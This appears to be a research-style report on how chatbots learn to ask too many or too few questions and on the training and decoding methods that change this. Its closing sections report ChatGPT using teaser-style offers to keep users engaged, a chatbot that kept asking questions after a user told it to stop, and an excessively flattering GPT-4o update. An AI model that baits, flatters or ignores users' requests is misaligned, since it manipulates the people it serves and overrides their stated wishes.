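Adding statements keeps all the original data. The simplest way is to repeat existing ones, but the model may then overlearn their wording. Writing new ones takes more work, and a language model that writes them can introduce new faults. *ToolDial* (2025) gave GPT-4o 23 different sequences of actions to follow because the dialogues it wrote without guidance were repetitive and monotonous. Generated text also needs checking. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a model trained on dialogues with GPT-4o's unfiltered reasoning added did worse than one trained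 on the dialogues alone.

Removing the question from the end of a mixed reply takes little effort and keeps a statement that fits the context. However, the user's next message in the training conversation often answers that question. If the chatbot no longer asks which kind of tomatoes the user grows, the answer "cherry tomatoes, mostly" doesn't follow from anything the chatbot said. Developers can avoid this by editing a reply only where the model is learning to write it, and leaving it intact where it is history for later replies.

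Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count for less. Training minimizes the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the example replies, and developers can multiply each reply's contribution by a weight w:

loss = −Σ w × ln p(reply | conversation)

Weighting replies that contain a question by 3/7 and statements by 1 has the same expected effect as dropping four sevenths of the questions at random. Differences in reply length can distort the balance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fine-tuning formula that divides each reply's loss by its number of tokens, so the first word of a five-token question counts four times as much as the first word of a twenty-token statement. If all questions and statements had those lengths, a dataset with equal numbers of each would teach the model to open with a question 80% of the time. Averaging the loss over all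 the tokens in a large batch instead mostly avoids the problem.

### How far the question rate should fall

A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the proportions in each context. Suppose a context occurs n times in the data and k of the replies to it contain a question. Leaving the exact wording aside, the loss for a model that asks a question with probability q is:

−k ln q − (n − k) ln(1 − q)

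This is smallest when q = k/n, the share of questions in the data. The odds of a question, q/(1 − q), are then k/(n − k). If developers give every question a weight of w and leave the statements alone, the odds become wk/(n − k), so they have been multiplied by w. The odds in the dataset as a whole are multiplied by w too, which means that w is the new data odds divided by the old. For every context:

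new odds = old odds × (new data odds / old data odds)

Reducing questions from 70% to 50% of the training data lowers the odds of a question in the data from 7/3 to 1, which divides the model's odds of asking one in every context by 7/3. In a context where the model asks a question 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 27/7, or about 3.9, which is a question rate of 79%. The chance that five independent candidates are all questions (q^5) falls from 59% to 32%, so a filter that rejects questions would still have no candidate to send on nearly a third of these turns.

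Contexts with a higher question rate improve even less. Where the rate is 99%, the same change lowers it to 98% and reduces the chance of five questions from 95% to 89%. If the data contains no statements for some context, no weight will help, and someone has to write them.

### Balance within contexts

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 replies follow emotional news, and 90% of those contain a question. The other 4,000 follow other messages, and 40% of them contain one. The overall rate is again 70%. The table compares dropping questions only after emotional news with dropping them at random until the dataset is even.

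| Context | Original data | Questions dropped at random | Questions dropped only after emotional news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional news | 90% | 79% | 50% |
| Other messages | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| All replies, if users send the same mix of messages | 70% | 57% | 46% |

Dropping questions at random produces a dataset with 3,000 questions and 3,000 statements, yet a model trained on it would still ask a question in 57% of its replies. Most of the dropped questions follow emotional news, so such news makes up a smaller part of the new dataset, but users will mention it as often as before.

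Developers could lower the question rate after emotional news to 50% by dropping eight out of nine replies that ask a question, whatever the context. But the rate for other messages would then fall to 7%, so the chatbot would seldom ask about anything else. Balancing by context avoids this but leaves 5,200 replies, compared with 6,000 when replies are dropped at random to even out the whole dataset. Reweighting by context would keep all 10,000.

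These predictions assume that the model fits its data well and that only the proportions change. The first assumption is roughly true. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as adapting a model towards the distribution of behavior in its examples, and See and colleagues could set their model's question rate almost anywhere by choosing its training examples. But developers often stop training before the model fully fits the data, so some of its earlier habits remain.

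The calculation also assumes the system draws replies according to the model's probabilities. In the simplified choice between a question and a statement, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the rebalanced 79% back to 94%. Developers who rebalance the data may therefore also need to change how the system picks its words.

### What Viola's developers changed

Cho and colleagues changed the training data of Viola, an Alexa Prize chatbot from the University of Southern California, to prevent bad replies. They wanted to fix problems in the data where they could, then remove any hand-written rules that were no longer needed. They fine-tuned one copy of DialoGPT on Viola's conversations that users had rated at least 4 out of 5 or that had lasted more than 20 turns, leaving out very short ones. For another copy, they took conversations rated 1 and had GPT-3 write an alternative to each of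 the bot's replies.

The researchers did not set out to reduce questions. They do not report how often their models wrote question-only replies, and they do not describe a filter for questions or a dataset balanced between questions and statements. Of the four GPT-3 alternatives they print, two remove a question and two add one. When a user wanted to learn about Jesus and religion, Viola replied, "Ok. Do you like being alone?" GPT-3's version offered to discuss the Bible. When another user asked for any topic other than chicken, GPT-3's version asked whether they liked to talk about chicken. Training on long conversations could even have encouraged questions, if questions had kept those conversations going.

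One of Viola's rules probably removed some questions. It rejected candidate replies whose last sentence closely matched the last sentence of one of the bot's earlier replies, so it could filter out a closing question that the bot had already asked.

The ratings do not show whether the new data helped. Conversations with replies from the model trained on GPT-3's alternatives received high ratings, but the ranker rarely chose those replies. Viola's average rating rose from 3.36 to 3.40 in the week after the team introduced a ranker trained on their own labels, but this ranker changed only which reply Viola chose. The researchers say an earlier comparison of rankers was not well controlled because technical faults also affected the ratings.

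### A model that learned to apologize

There is better evidence about a different habit, apologizing. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected 7,881 conversations in which crowdworkers responded graciously when someone objected to an offensive remark. They fine-tuned a version of BlenderBot on the training portion to teach it to do the same. Training on these conversations alone would have produced a model that apologized constantly, so they gave equal weight to Blended Skill Talk, a collection of ordinary chats. They then counted the replies that contained the word "sorry".

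| Model | After an objection | In ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning on both datasets | 98.4% | 6.1% |

The odds of the model saying "sorry" rose more than 300-fold after an objection but only 1.3-fold in ordinary conversation. Fine-tuning can therefore change a habit in one context while barely affecting it in another, if the data contains suitable examples of both. People found the new model about as engaging as the old one.

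In an earlier version, the ordinary chats came with short descriptions of the speakers and the apology data did not. The model apparently learned to associate a missing description with apologizing. It said "sorry" in 25% of its replies to ordinary messages, and only 40% of those uses were appropriate. Similarly, if all the added statements are longer than the original replies, or come from conversations about science, the model may learn to make statements only in conversations like those and keep asking questions everywhere else.

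Even the final model sometimes relied on superficial cues. When a user said it was sexist that women once could not vote, the model apologized as if it had said something offensive.

The choice of ordinary conversations also matters. In Blended Skill Talk, most of the ten most frequent four-word phrases come from questions, such as "do you like to" and "What is your favorite". A developer who adds this dataset to preserve a model's general skills would also add stock questions.

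The experiment also shows how decoding can make a model's replies less varied than its training data. Five distinct replies, all containing "I'm sorry, I", made up 85% of what the model said after an objection, though that phrase occurs in only 2% of the human replies it learned from. Ung and colleagues used beam search and suggest that random sampling would give more varied replies.

### A model that forgot how to answer

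*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024), which tried to teach a model to ask better questions, provides the closest documented case of question collapse caused by fine-tuning. The researchers gave a small model everyday tasks, such as recommending a book, and let it ask a simulated user up to three questions. GPT-4, which could see the user's profile, wrote an ideal answer to each task. For each task and user, the researchers generated ten conversations, selected the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and fine-tuned the model on the questions in that conversation.

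When the training data contained only questions, the model's answers got worse with each round of training. The researchers explain that a model trained this way can forget how to answer and always ask questions instead. They solved the problem by having the previous version of the model write an answer, which they added to the end of each conversation. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks.

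The corrected data had about two questions for every answer, because roughly equal numbers of conversations had one, two and three questions. The model could still answer because the data included examples of answering when an answer was due, which supports balancing by context. However, Andukuri and colleagues measured the quality of the model's answers, not how often it asked questions, so it is unclear how close the first version came to asking a question every time.

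Another model, trained on GPT-4's ideal answers, did no better than the original, apparently because those answers used details from the profile that the conversation had not revealed, which taught the model to make things up. Anyone who writes statements for a rebalanced dataset should therefore leave out facts that the chatbot could not know, or it may learn to invent facts.

### Teaching a model which questions to avoid

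Developers can also target bad questions directly. In *I already said that! Degenerating redundant questions in open-domain dialogue systems*, Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2023) built pairs of examples that differ in a single fact about the user. "What is your favourite kind of meat?" is reasonable in one example but redundant in the other, where the user is a vegan. Training raised the question's probability in the first case and lowered it in the second, using a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each discouraged word, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A combination of their training, decoding and classifier methods reduced the share of redundant questions from 27.2% to 8.7%.

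Matched pairs prevent the model from relying on differences in topic or style, but making them takes work. Human annotators kept only about half of the roughly 100,000 automatically generated examples. The results also do not show whether the model asked fewer questions. When it produced a reply without a question, the researchers made it continue from a question word so that they could compare the quality of questions from different models. This is sensible for that comparison, but a test of rebalancing would have to let the model reply without asking a question.

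### How many examples it takes

A fairly small dataset can change how a model responds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites research in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched more than 50,000 noisy ones, and recommends mixing short and long replies. Ung and colleagues used about 6,300 training conversations. Neither figure shows how many statements it would take to correct a habit of asking too many questions. That number probably depends on how strong the habit is and how many contexts it affects.

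Small changes can also have unwanted effects. In *OPT-IML* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and tried making dialogue 0.5% of the training mix. The model became worse at tasks when the prompt contained no examples, and some of the dialogue data made it worse at answering in the required format. The researchers left dialogue out of the final model's training mix.

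The type of training data affects more than how often a chatbot asks questions. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same BlenderBot model for their Alexa Prize chatbot. The copy trained on fact-based conversations gave facts even when users didn't want them, so the researchers trained the other on DailyDialog, and it offered opinions and personal experiences. A developer who replaces questions with facts in the training data could easily end up with a chatbot that lectures.

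Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make replies less varied. *Prompting for a conversation* (Valvoda, Fang and Vandyke, 2022) compared fine-tuning with training only a prompt that adapts to each message, which leaves the model unchanged. The trained prompts gave considerably more diverse replies. Developers who rebalance a small dataset should therefore check whether the new statements are just a few stock sentences.

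### Overcorrection and lost empathy

A model that asks too few questions can be as tiresome as one that asks too many. Some users of Hardy and colleagues' chatbot, for example, had little to say when it made a statement without asking a question. Removing questions also does not improve the remaining statements. *Clarification Is Not Enough* reports that even fine-tuned models struggle to give a good answer after a clarifying question.

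Reducing one type of reply makes the others more common, whether or not they are better. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) describes an interviewing chatbot that asked for concrete examples in 58.5% of its questions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, reduced this to 22.2%. Requests to elaborate rose from 27.4% to around 50%, which the researchers suspect was an overcorrection. But requests to elaborate would have reached 51% if all the other types had grown in proportion to fill the gap. Similarly, deleting "What do you do for work?" from a dataset may make the model ask about pets more often.

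Emotional conversations are the hardest to rebalance. A question about someone's bad news can show concern, and a chatbot that stops asking may seem cold. Stock sympathy is a poor substitute. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that talk to patients, warns that presumptuous empathy can feel patronizing and erode trust. It is better to respond to what the person said. If a user writes that their dog of fourteen years has died, "Fourteen years is a long time to have had him" shows that the chatbot was listening and lets the user decide whether to say more.

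### When later training brings the habit back

Developers often train a model further after fine-tuning, which can raise or lower the question rate again depending on what they reward. Andukuri and colleagues cite research linking training on human preferences to fewer follow-up questions. By contrast, *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward questions that uncover missing information. Such questions help when a task is unclear, but a model could carry the habit into casual conversation if its training includes no examples of when to stop.

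The order of the data may matter too. *Shall Your Data Strategy Work?* (2025) estimates how much different kinds of examples influence a model, and concludes that clarification examples work better late in training. If the same is true of questions in general, a few question-heavy examples at the end could undo some of an earlier rebalancing, so developers should measure the question rate after every stage.

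### How to test the remedy

A proper experiment would fine-tune the same model on four versions of one dataset. The first would be the original, and the second a random sample of it, to show the effect of having less data. Researchers would create the third by dropping questions at random until half the replies contained one, and the fourth by balancing each context separately. They would make the last three versions the same size and train several models on each, since results can vary between training runs.

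A test of rebalancing should match questions and statements for topic, length and warmth. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether users were reacting to fewer questions or to longer, friendlier replies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) is a useful example of this kind of control. It used 1,200 short dialogues to teach a model each of several ideas of what it is. Another model checked that none of the dialogues stated or implied a preference, intention or action, so any such behavior that appeared later could not have come directly from the examples.

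Each model would then generate 200 candidates for each of several hundred new messages, with no filter or ranker. If the true rate of questions for a message were 90%, the estimate from 200 candidates would have a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with seven from twenty candidates. The researchers could check whether random dropping had divided the odds of a question by about the same number in every context, as the formula predicts. They would also count how often five candidates were all questions, and have people rate the statements without being told which model wrote them. Some messages should be impossible to answer well without a clarifying question, to test whether the model still asks when it needs to.

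Finally, the researchers would randomly assign users to the different models for several weeks and compare ratings, complaints and how many users came back.

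## Can a model be told when to ask?

Rebalancing changes how often a model asks questions, but it does not let a developer choose a question for one turn and a statement for the next. Other methods do, or at least discourage particular questions, while leaving the mix of training data alone. To see what they can and can't replace, it helps to split the probability of a statement into two factors:

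p(this statement | message) = p(any statement | message) × p(this statement | message, any statement)

The first factor is how often the model replies to that message with a statement rather than a question, and the second is which statement it makes. Randomly dropping questions from the training data changes only the first. A developer who can set the first factor directly has less need to rebalance the data, but the model still has to learn to make good statements.

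### Control tokens

A control token is a marker in the model's input that specifies the type of reply to produce. Alquist's developers needed one because their bot combined scripted dialogues with generated replies. When a user went off script, DialoGPT wrote the next reply, and the developers could not predict whether it would be a question. This mattered because the bot has to wait for an answer after a question but can go straight to its next scripted line after a statement.

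The developers had already split their training turns into questions and statements. *Alquist 4.0* explains that they then started each input with a marker for the type of reply that followed, and trained the model to produce that reply. In live conversations, the system supplied the marker. In one example, a user mentions drawing pictures, which the script did not anticipate, and the bot generates a question about what kind of pictures. When the user answers that they are usually portraits, the bot generates a remark that portraits are hard to make, then asks the scripted question "Do you visit galleries?" Both replies contain a question because the developers wanted smooth transitions rather than fewer questions.

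Splitting the turns also changes the balance of the data. The earlier example had 4,000 question-only replies, 3,000 mixed replies and 3,000 statements. If every mixed reply is split into one statement and one question, the model learns from 7,000 questions and 6,000 statements, so the share containing a question falls from 70% to 54%. The model no longer learns to write mixed replies, but the system can build one by generating a statement and then a question.

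The developers trained three sizes of DialoGPT on each of five datasets, then tested the markers on 1,000 short conversations. For each conversation, every model wrote five replies with the question marker and five with the statement marker. Of the 15 models, 13 produced the requested type more than 90% of the time. The developers also judged whether each model's questions were acceptable responses to 100 unexpected messages. The table shows the results for the largest model, which had 762 million parameters.

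| Training data | Replies of the requested type | Acceptable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alquist's scripted dialogues | 92.1% | 65% |
| DailyDialog | 96.6% | 62% |
| Topical-Chat (conversations about facts) | 99.0% | 43% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 84.5% | 77% |
| Mixture of four datasets, without EmpatheticDialogues | 98.4% | 71% |

The model that followed the question marker most reliably produced the worst questions, while the best came from the model that followed it least. Ignoring the marker was sometimes sensible. When a user asked "are you a mystic", the model ignored it and answered that it was not and did not believe in magic, whereas strictly following the marker would have left the user without an answer.

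The accuracy figures combine both markers, so they do not show how often the model avoided asking a question when told to make a statement. An accuracy of 84.5% could mean that the model always made a statement when told to but asked a question only 69% of the time when told to, or the reverse. The developers also rated only the questions, so their results do not show whether the statements were good.

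The marker controls whether the model asks, but not what it asks. In 10% of the rated cases, even the best model for unexpected messages asked about something the user had already said. With other training data and model sizes, the figure was as high as 32%. For example, one model asked "Have you ever been to Canada?" when the user had just said they had never been abroad.

Control tokens can save time compared with filtering, because a system that needs a statement can request one directly instead of generating twenty candidates to look for one that passes the filter. On a graphics processor, the largest model took 186 milliseconds to write one reply, 347 to write five and 726 to write twenty. Without a graphics processor, even one reply took 673 milliseconds. Alquist's developers still generated several candidates so that a ranker could choose the best. They set a limit of 400 milliseconds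 and started with five candidates, but cut this to three when the rest of the system slowed down.

A control token does not make up for missing examples. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only 600 of the 3,000 statements in the training data respond to emotional news. If the token is set to "statement" after a user shares bad news, the model may produce one better suited to small talk. Removing questions from the training data would not help, so someone has to write more statements that respond to emotional news.

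See and colleagues' eleven settings worked on the same principle, but set the overall share of questions instead of the type of the next reply. Both methods require fine-tuning once, after which the developer can change the setting without retraining. Rebalancing fixes the question rate during training, so each new target requires training again. But a rebalanced model needs no separate mechanism to determine when a question fits, while a control token relies on a rule or another model for that.

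### Changing the scores of question words

Weighted decoding requires no training. At each step, the system adds a weight w to the score of every word on a list:

new score = ln p(word) + w

Weighted decoding multiplies a word's probability by e^w, where w is the weight, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose question words have a 90% chance of opening a reply, or odds of 9 to 1. A weight of −2 divides the odds by about 7.4, which lowers the chance to 55%. A weight of −0.85 would lower it to 79%, the same result as reducing questions from 70% to 50% of the training data. Weighted decoding and random rebalancing therefore have much the same effect on the opening word, but a developer can change the weight between turns.

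The system applies the weight wherever a listed word could appear, not just at the start of a sentence, so See and colleagues also suppressed statements like "I'm learning how to knit." Many questions also begin with words such as "do" and "are", which are common in statements. Applying the weight only at the start of a sentence would avoid much of this problem, but would still miss a question like "You went alone?"

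Weights on question words also interfere with penalties on repeated phrases. Suppose a developer who wants more questions gives "do you" a weight of +2, while a separate rule subtracts 3 from any phrase the bot has already used. The phrase gets a bonus of 2 the first time and a net penalty of 1 after that, so the setting no longer encourages questions. If the developer wants fewer questions and uses −2, the two penalties add up to −5 once the phrase has been used. This divides the odds of the phrase by 148 instead of 7.4, and a bot that began with a reasonable number of questions may soon stop asking any that start with "do you".

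A complete ban on repeated phrases is cruder still. The version of BlenderBot that Mai and Carson-Berndsen used could not repeat a sequence of four tokens. If each word is one token, asking "Do you have any pets?" would stop the model from later asking "Do you have any allergies?", even if the user had asked for a recipe. Yet the model could still ask "What kind of dog do you have?" after the user said they had no pets. The researchers point out that this type of rule cannot catch a redundant question that is worded differently.

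### Training against bad replies

The loss that Mai and Carson-Berndsen used to discourage redundant questions comes from a more general method, unlikelihood training. It adds a penalty for unwanted words to the ordinary loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(good word) − α Σ ln(1 − p(bad word))

The number α sets how much the penalty counts. A bad word that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the second sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The method therefore acts most strongly on the bad words the model is most likely to produce. If developers only drop a question from the data, it can keep much of the probability it had from earlier training.

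Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used this method to reduce repetition, among other faults. On a PersonaChat-type dataset, it reduced copying from the conversation by 69% and repetition within a reply by 89%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted human replies. But suppressing one habit can strengthen another, as it can with rebalancing. When they penalized only copying in a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, repetition within its replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

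They also tried penalizing words only to the extent that the model used them more often than people did. This penalty falls to zero as the model's rate approaches the human rate, so it is less likely to overcorrect. With a suitable α, the model used common words about as often as people do but lost a little accuracy. A similar penalty on questions would be an obvious alternative to rebalancing, but the researchers penalized only individual words.

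Mai and Carson-Berndsen built their matched pairs from ordinary conversations. If a user had answered a question with "Yes, I have two girls", the researchers moved that fact into the model's input before the question, making the question redundant. They did not penalize the first two tokens of the question. The model therefore learned to avoid "What do you do for a living?" in the wrong context, but it could still start a question with "What do". To reduce the number of questions, a developer would have to penalize the openings as well.

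They tested the method on 50 long conversations between people and BlenderBot. Each version wrote a new question wherever the original had asked one. They also trained a classifier to recognize redundant questions and used it to filter the candidates.

| Method | Redundant questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2% |
| Filter | 15.4% |
| Unlikelihood training | 11.4% |
| Both | 8.7% |

This is unusually direct evidence on whether to filter a model's replies or change the model. The filter removed 43% of the redundant questions, and training removed 58%. The researchers attribute the filter's weaker result to its classifier, which was right only 88.6% of the time, and to cases where every candidate reply contained a redundant question. Training reduced the number of bad candidates, so combining the two methods gave the filter more good replies to choose from. When annotators preferred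 one version's questions, they chose the combined method 62.1% of the time.

The trained model was good at spotting direct conflicts between a question and what the user had already said. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so the model is less likely to ask a question with higher perplexity. The perplexity of "What do you do for a living?" rose from 2.06 to 68.5 when the user had said they were a software engineer, but only from 2.04 to 2.42 when the user had said they had a dog. It also rose only slightly, to 3.41, when the user was still in high school, because the model had not learned that a high school student probably has no job.

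The side effects depend on the method. Unlikelihood training raised the average perplexity of good questions from 12.2 to 12.5. Another method, which trained the model to represent good and redundant questions differently, raised it to 14.4. The researchers concluded that the second model was confusing redundant questions with questions in general. Their approach also needs a list of facts about the user at every turn, which nearly doubled reply time. Rebalancing adds no delay, but it cannot teach a model that the same question is suitable for one user and redundant for another.

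### Choosing when to ask

ESConv, a large collection of conversations about emotional problems, can be used to study when a question is appropriate. It labels each reply by the supporter with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting the person's feelings, reassuring them or making a suggestion. In test data drawn from ESConv, questions made up 24.8% of replies while the supporter was exploring the problem, 10.0% while comforting the person and 7.0% while helping them act. A model that asked questions at the same rate throughout a conversation would ask too few at the start and too many at the end.

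Language models often favor one or two strategies, but not always questions. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, asked models to pick a strategy and write a reply. People had asked a question in 16.6% of the examples, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT each chose to ask in only 1.4%. They chose reassurance in 60% and 64% of cases, compared with 17.9% for people. LLaMA2-70B asked slightly more often than people did, at 19.6%. A remedy that reduced questions would have made the imbalance in GPT-4 and ChatGPT worse.

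To measure favoritism, the researchers gave each strategy a preference score based on how often the model chose it when another was correct. The scores average 1, and their standard deviation is the *preference bias*. A model that favored no strategy would have a bias of 0, while ChatGPT's was 1.38. Asking ChatGPT to revise its own replies raised the bias to 1.60, or to 1.53 if it wrote itself feedback first.

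A separate planner worked better. The researchers fine-tuned a small model to choose the next strategy, using data spread evenly across the strategies, and then told ChatGPT which one to use. The bias fell to 0.36. Annotators found the new replies more satisfying than ChatGPT's ordinary ones in 61.1% of comparisons and less satisfying in 25.0%. The share of poor replies fell from 16.7% to 8.0%, and to 3.8% when ChatGPT was given the strategy the human supporter had used. A planner can thus decide how to set a control token, but training this one depended on a form of rebalancing.

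Another option is preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), increases this margin:

ln [new p(better) / old p(better)] − ln [new p(worse) / old p(worse)]

The old probabilities come from the model before this stage of training. Zhao, Sui and colleagues argue in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* that ordinary fine-tuning is too rigid because it treats one human reply as the standard and ignores the trade-offs between strategies. Training on pairs of replies can teach the model that a question would be acceptable but a suggestion would be better.

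Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, found that training on preference pairs with ordinary DPO led models to rely heavily on questions. Their fine-tuned models already favored some strategies before DPO. In four samples of 500 replies, people had asked questions in 93 to 110, while the model they examined chose to ask in 120 to 135. The researchers attribute the reliance on questions after DPO to pairs that combine two judgments. A reply may be worse because it asks a question at the wrong time, or because it asks at the right time but sounds cold, and the pair does not show which. They therefore trained one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply, with separate pairs for each. The table shows the preference bias for two base models.

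| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 1.03 |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Separate models, fine-tuning only | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Separate models, fine-tuning and DPO | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on human replies. Ordinary DPO added almost nothing, but applying DPO after separating the two decisions roughly halved the remaining bias for Llama. Ordinary DPO also helped, without a second model, when the rejected reply in every pair was wrong in both strategy and wording. It then lowered the bias to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama.

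These figures cover all eight strategies, so they do not show how much the question rate changed. The method also required about 21,000 pairs for strategies and 12,000 for replies, which is far more work than dropping or reweighting examples. An automatic judge scored the final models slightly lower for helpfulness than models trained with ordinary DPO, but three psychology experts preferred the new Llama model on all four qualities compared, including helpfulness. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning instead, with rewards for choosing the right strategy and for the model's confidence in that choice.

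### Telling the model in the prompt

The easiest method is to write "do not end your replies with a question" in the prompt. This needs no training data, and unlike a control token or a list of words, an instruction can include a condition, such as asking only when the answer would change the advice. But models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation continues. No published study appears to have measured this decline for an instruction about questions, but recent studies have measured it for other instructions.

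In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected instructions about style and format from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns, and tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. They kept only instructions that models usually don't follow unless asked, so a ban on closing questions would qualify if the models normally ended most replies with one. When users gave a single instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by no more than 12%.

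Compliance fell further when users gradually added two more instructions, by 63% on average and by 40% even for the best model. A ban on questions may therefore fail sooner in a system prompt with many other rules. When users replaced an old instruction with a new one, compliance returned to about its original level, then often declined faster than before. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the best current assistants.

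Small models can lose track of instructions much sooner. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of users' instructions on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth, with an average of 79%. If it followed a ban on closing questions at that average rate, about one reply in five would still end with one. It also kept following some withdrawn instructions on 11% of the turns after a change, so the model might still avoid questions after a user lifted the ban. Asking the model to list the current instructions before each reply made it follow them less often, because its lists matched the real ones only 0.3% of the time.

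Repeating the instruction may work better. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example where two models had to rewrite a passage in 100 to 130 words at every turn. GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit throughout. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 words on the second turn and was still over the limit on the third, but complied again after a reminder on the fourth. This is only one conversation, but a developer can easily add a reminder to every turn, and it makes the input only slightly longer.

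An instruction can also make a filter more useful. Suppose a model ends 90% of its replies with a question, and an instruction reduces this to 35%, the failure rate Llama-3.1-8B had reached by the eighth turn. With five independent candidates, the chance that all of them end with a question falls from 59% to about 0.5%. The real figure would be higher because all five candidates come from the same conversation, and if the model has stopped following the instruction by then, all five may end with a question.

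## Do today's assistants ask too much, or too little?

Many users complain that assistants such as ChatGPT ask too many questions, while some researchers find that they ask too few. Both can be right, because most of the unwanted questions are offers to do more after a complete answer, while the researchers are concerned with assistants that answer without first asking for necessary information the user left out.

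### From offers to teasers

TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes a typical closing offer, in which ChatGPT would finish an answer and then ask whether the user wanted the information in a table. The writer knew he could ignore the offer, but ignoring it felt like leaving a friend's message unanswered. Turning off a setting for follow-up suggestions didn't help, and the offers stopped only after he told ChatGPT never to end a response with a question.

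By March 2026, these questions seemed to be disappearing. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) describes returning to ChatGPT after several months and finding that it no longer asked things like "Would you like to know more?" But the offers had taken another form. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, written after the release of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT fully explained heart valve replacement, then added "If you want, I can also explain" and a list of four topics. The last was famous people who had had the operation, with a remark that there were quite a few. The writer accepted that offer and spent half an hour reading about celebrities.

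This ending has no question mark, so a count of question marks would show a large improvement even though ChatGPT was still inviting the user to continue after almost every answer. The new wording was arguably worse, because a teaser holds back something interesting so that the user has to ask for it, whereas users who are offered a table know exactly what they will get. ChatGPT could have named three celebrities in the space it used to hint at them.

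OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement of 3 March, promised smoother conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". About two weeks later, OpenAI updated the model to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". The release notes gave "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*. OpenAI therefore agreed that the habit needed correcting, but its announcement of a fix doesn't show how well the fix worked. The complaints come from individual journalists, so they don't show how common the endings were.

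The habit is also older than these models. Borah and colleagues found that invitations to continue were among the largest groups of ordinary questions in WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Two later changes could make some closing offers unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, can decide whether an answer needs a diagram or a side-by-side comparison, so it has less reason to offer one. In the same month, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding assistant, that suggests the user's next message. The suggestion appears in the text box, where the user can accept it with the Tab key, edit it or ignore it.

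Ignoring a suggestion in the message box doesn't leave a question unanswered, and users can turn the feature off. It could still prolong conversations, since it is on by default and makes continuing very easy. Neither entry in the release notes covers whether closing offers became less common.

### Are the offers meant to keep people talking?

The writer who looked up the celebrities was convinced that ChatGPT's endings had more to do with engagement than with helpfulness. A more innocent explanation is that people often don't know what an assistant can do, and a specific offer can save them from working out what to ask for next. An offer such as "I can turn this into a shopping list" may both help users and keep them engaged.

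The public evidence about motive is indirect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company was changing how it used feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which suggests that its earlier methods overweighted immediate reactions. The same imbalance could favor teasers, because a user who asks for the names of the celebrities appears to have liked the reply. However, the post is about flattery and does not say how ChatGPT learned to make closing offers.

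The habit could have arisen without anyone planning it, since Pang and colleagues' chatbot also sought more information when they simply selected replies that users were likely to answer. OpenAI's quick correction in March 2026 fits an accident better than a deliberate strategy, but a company might also abandon a deliberate one that annoyed its customers. Stronger evidence would come from internal tests of ChatGPT with and without the offers, and from what OpenAI decided when it saw the results.

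Some people find these endings more than annoying. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They interviewed everyone, and smaller groups then kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a second interview. Many participants had no affordable therapist or didn't want to burden their friends, and they valued a listener who was always available and didn't judge them.

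Several participants compared the endings to the tricks social media companies use to hold attention. One told the chatbot that the conversation was over and that it should ask no more questions, but it still replied, saying that it wouldn't bother them. Another used a chatbot while distressed and said that its constant questions "really made me spiral worse". Talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. A third worried that a chatbot could encourage overthinking in people who were already stuck because of it.

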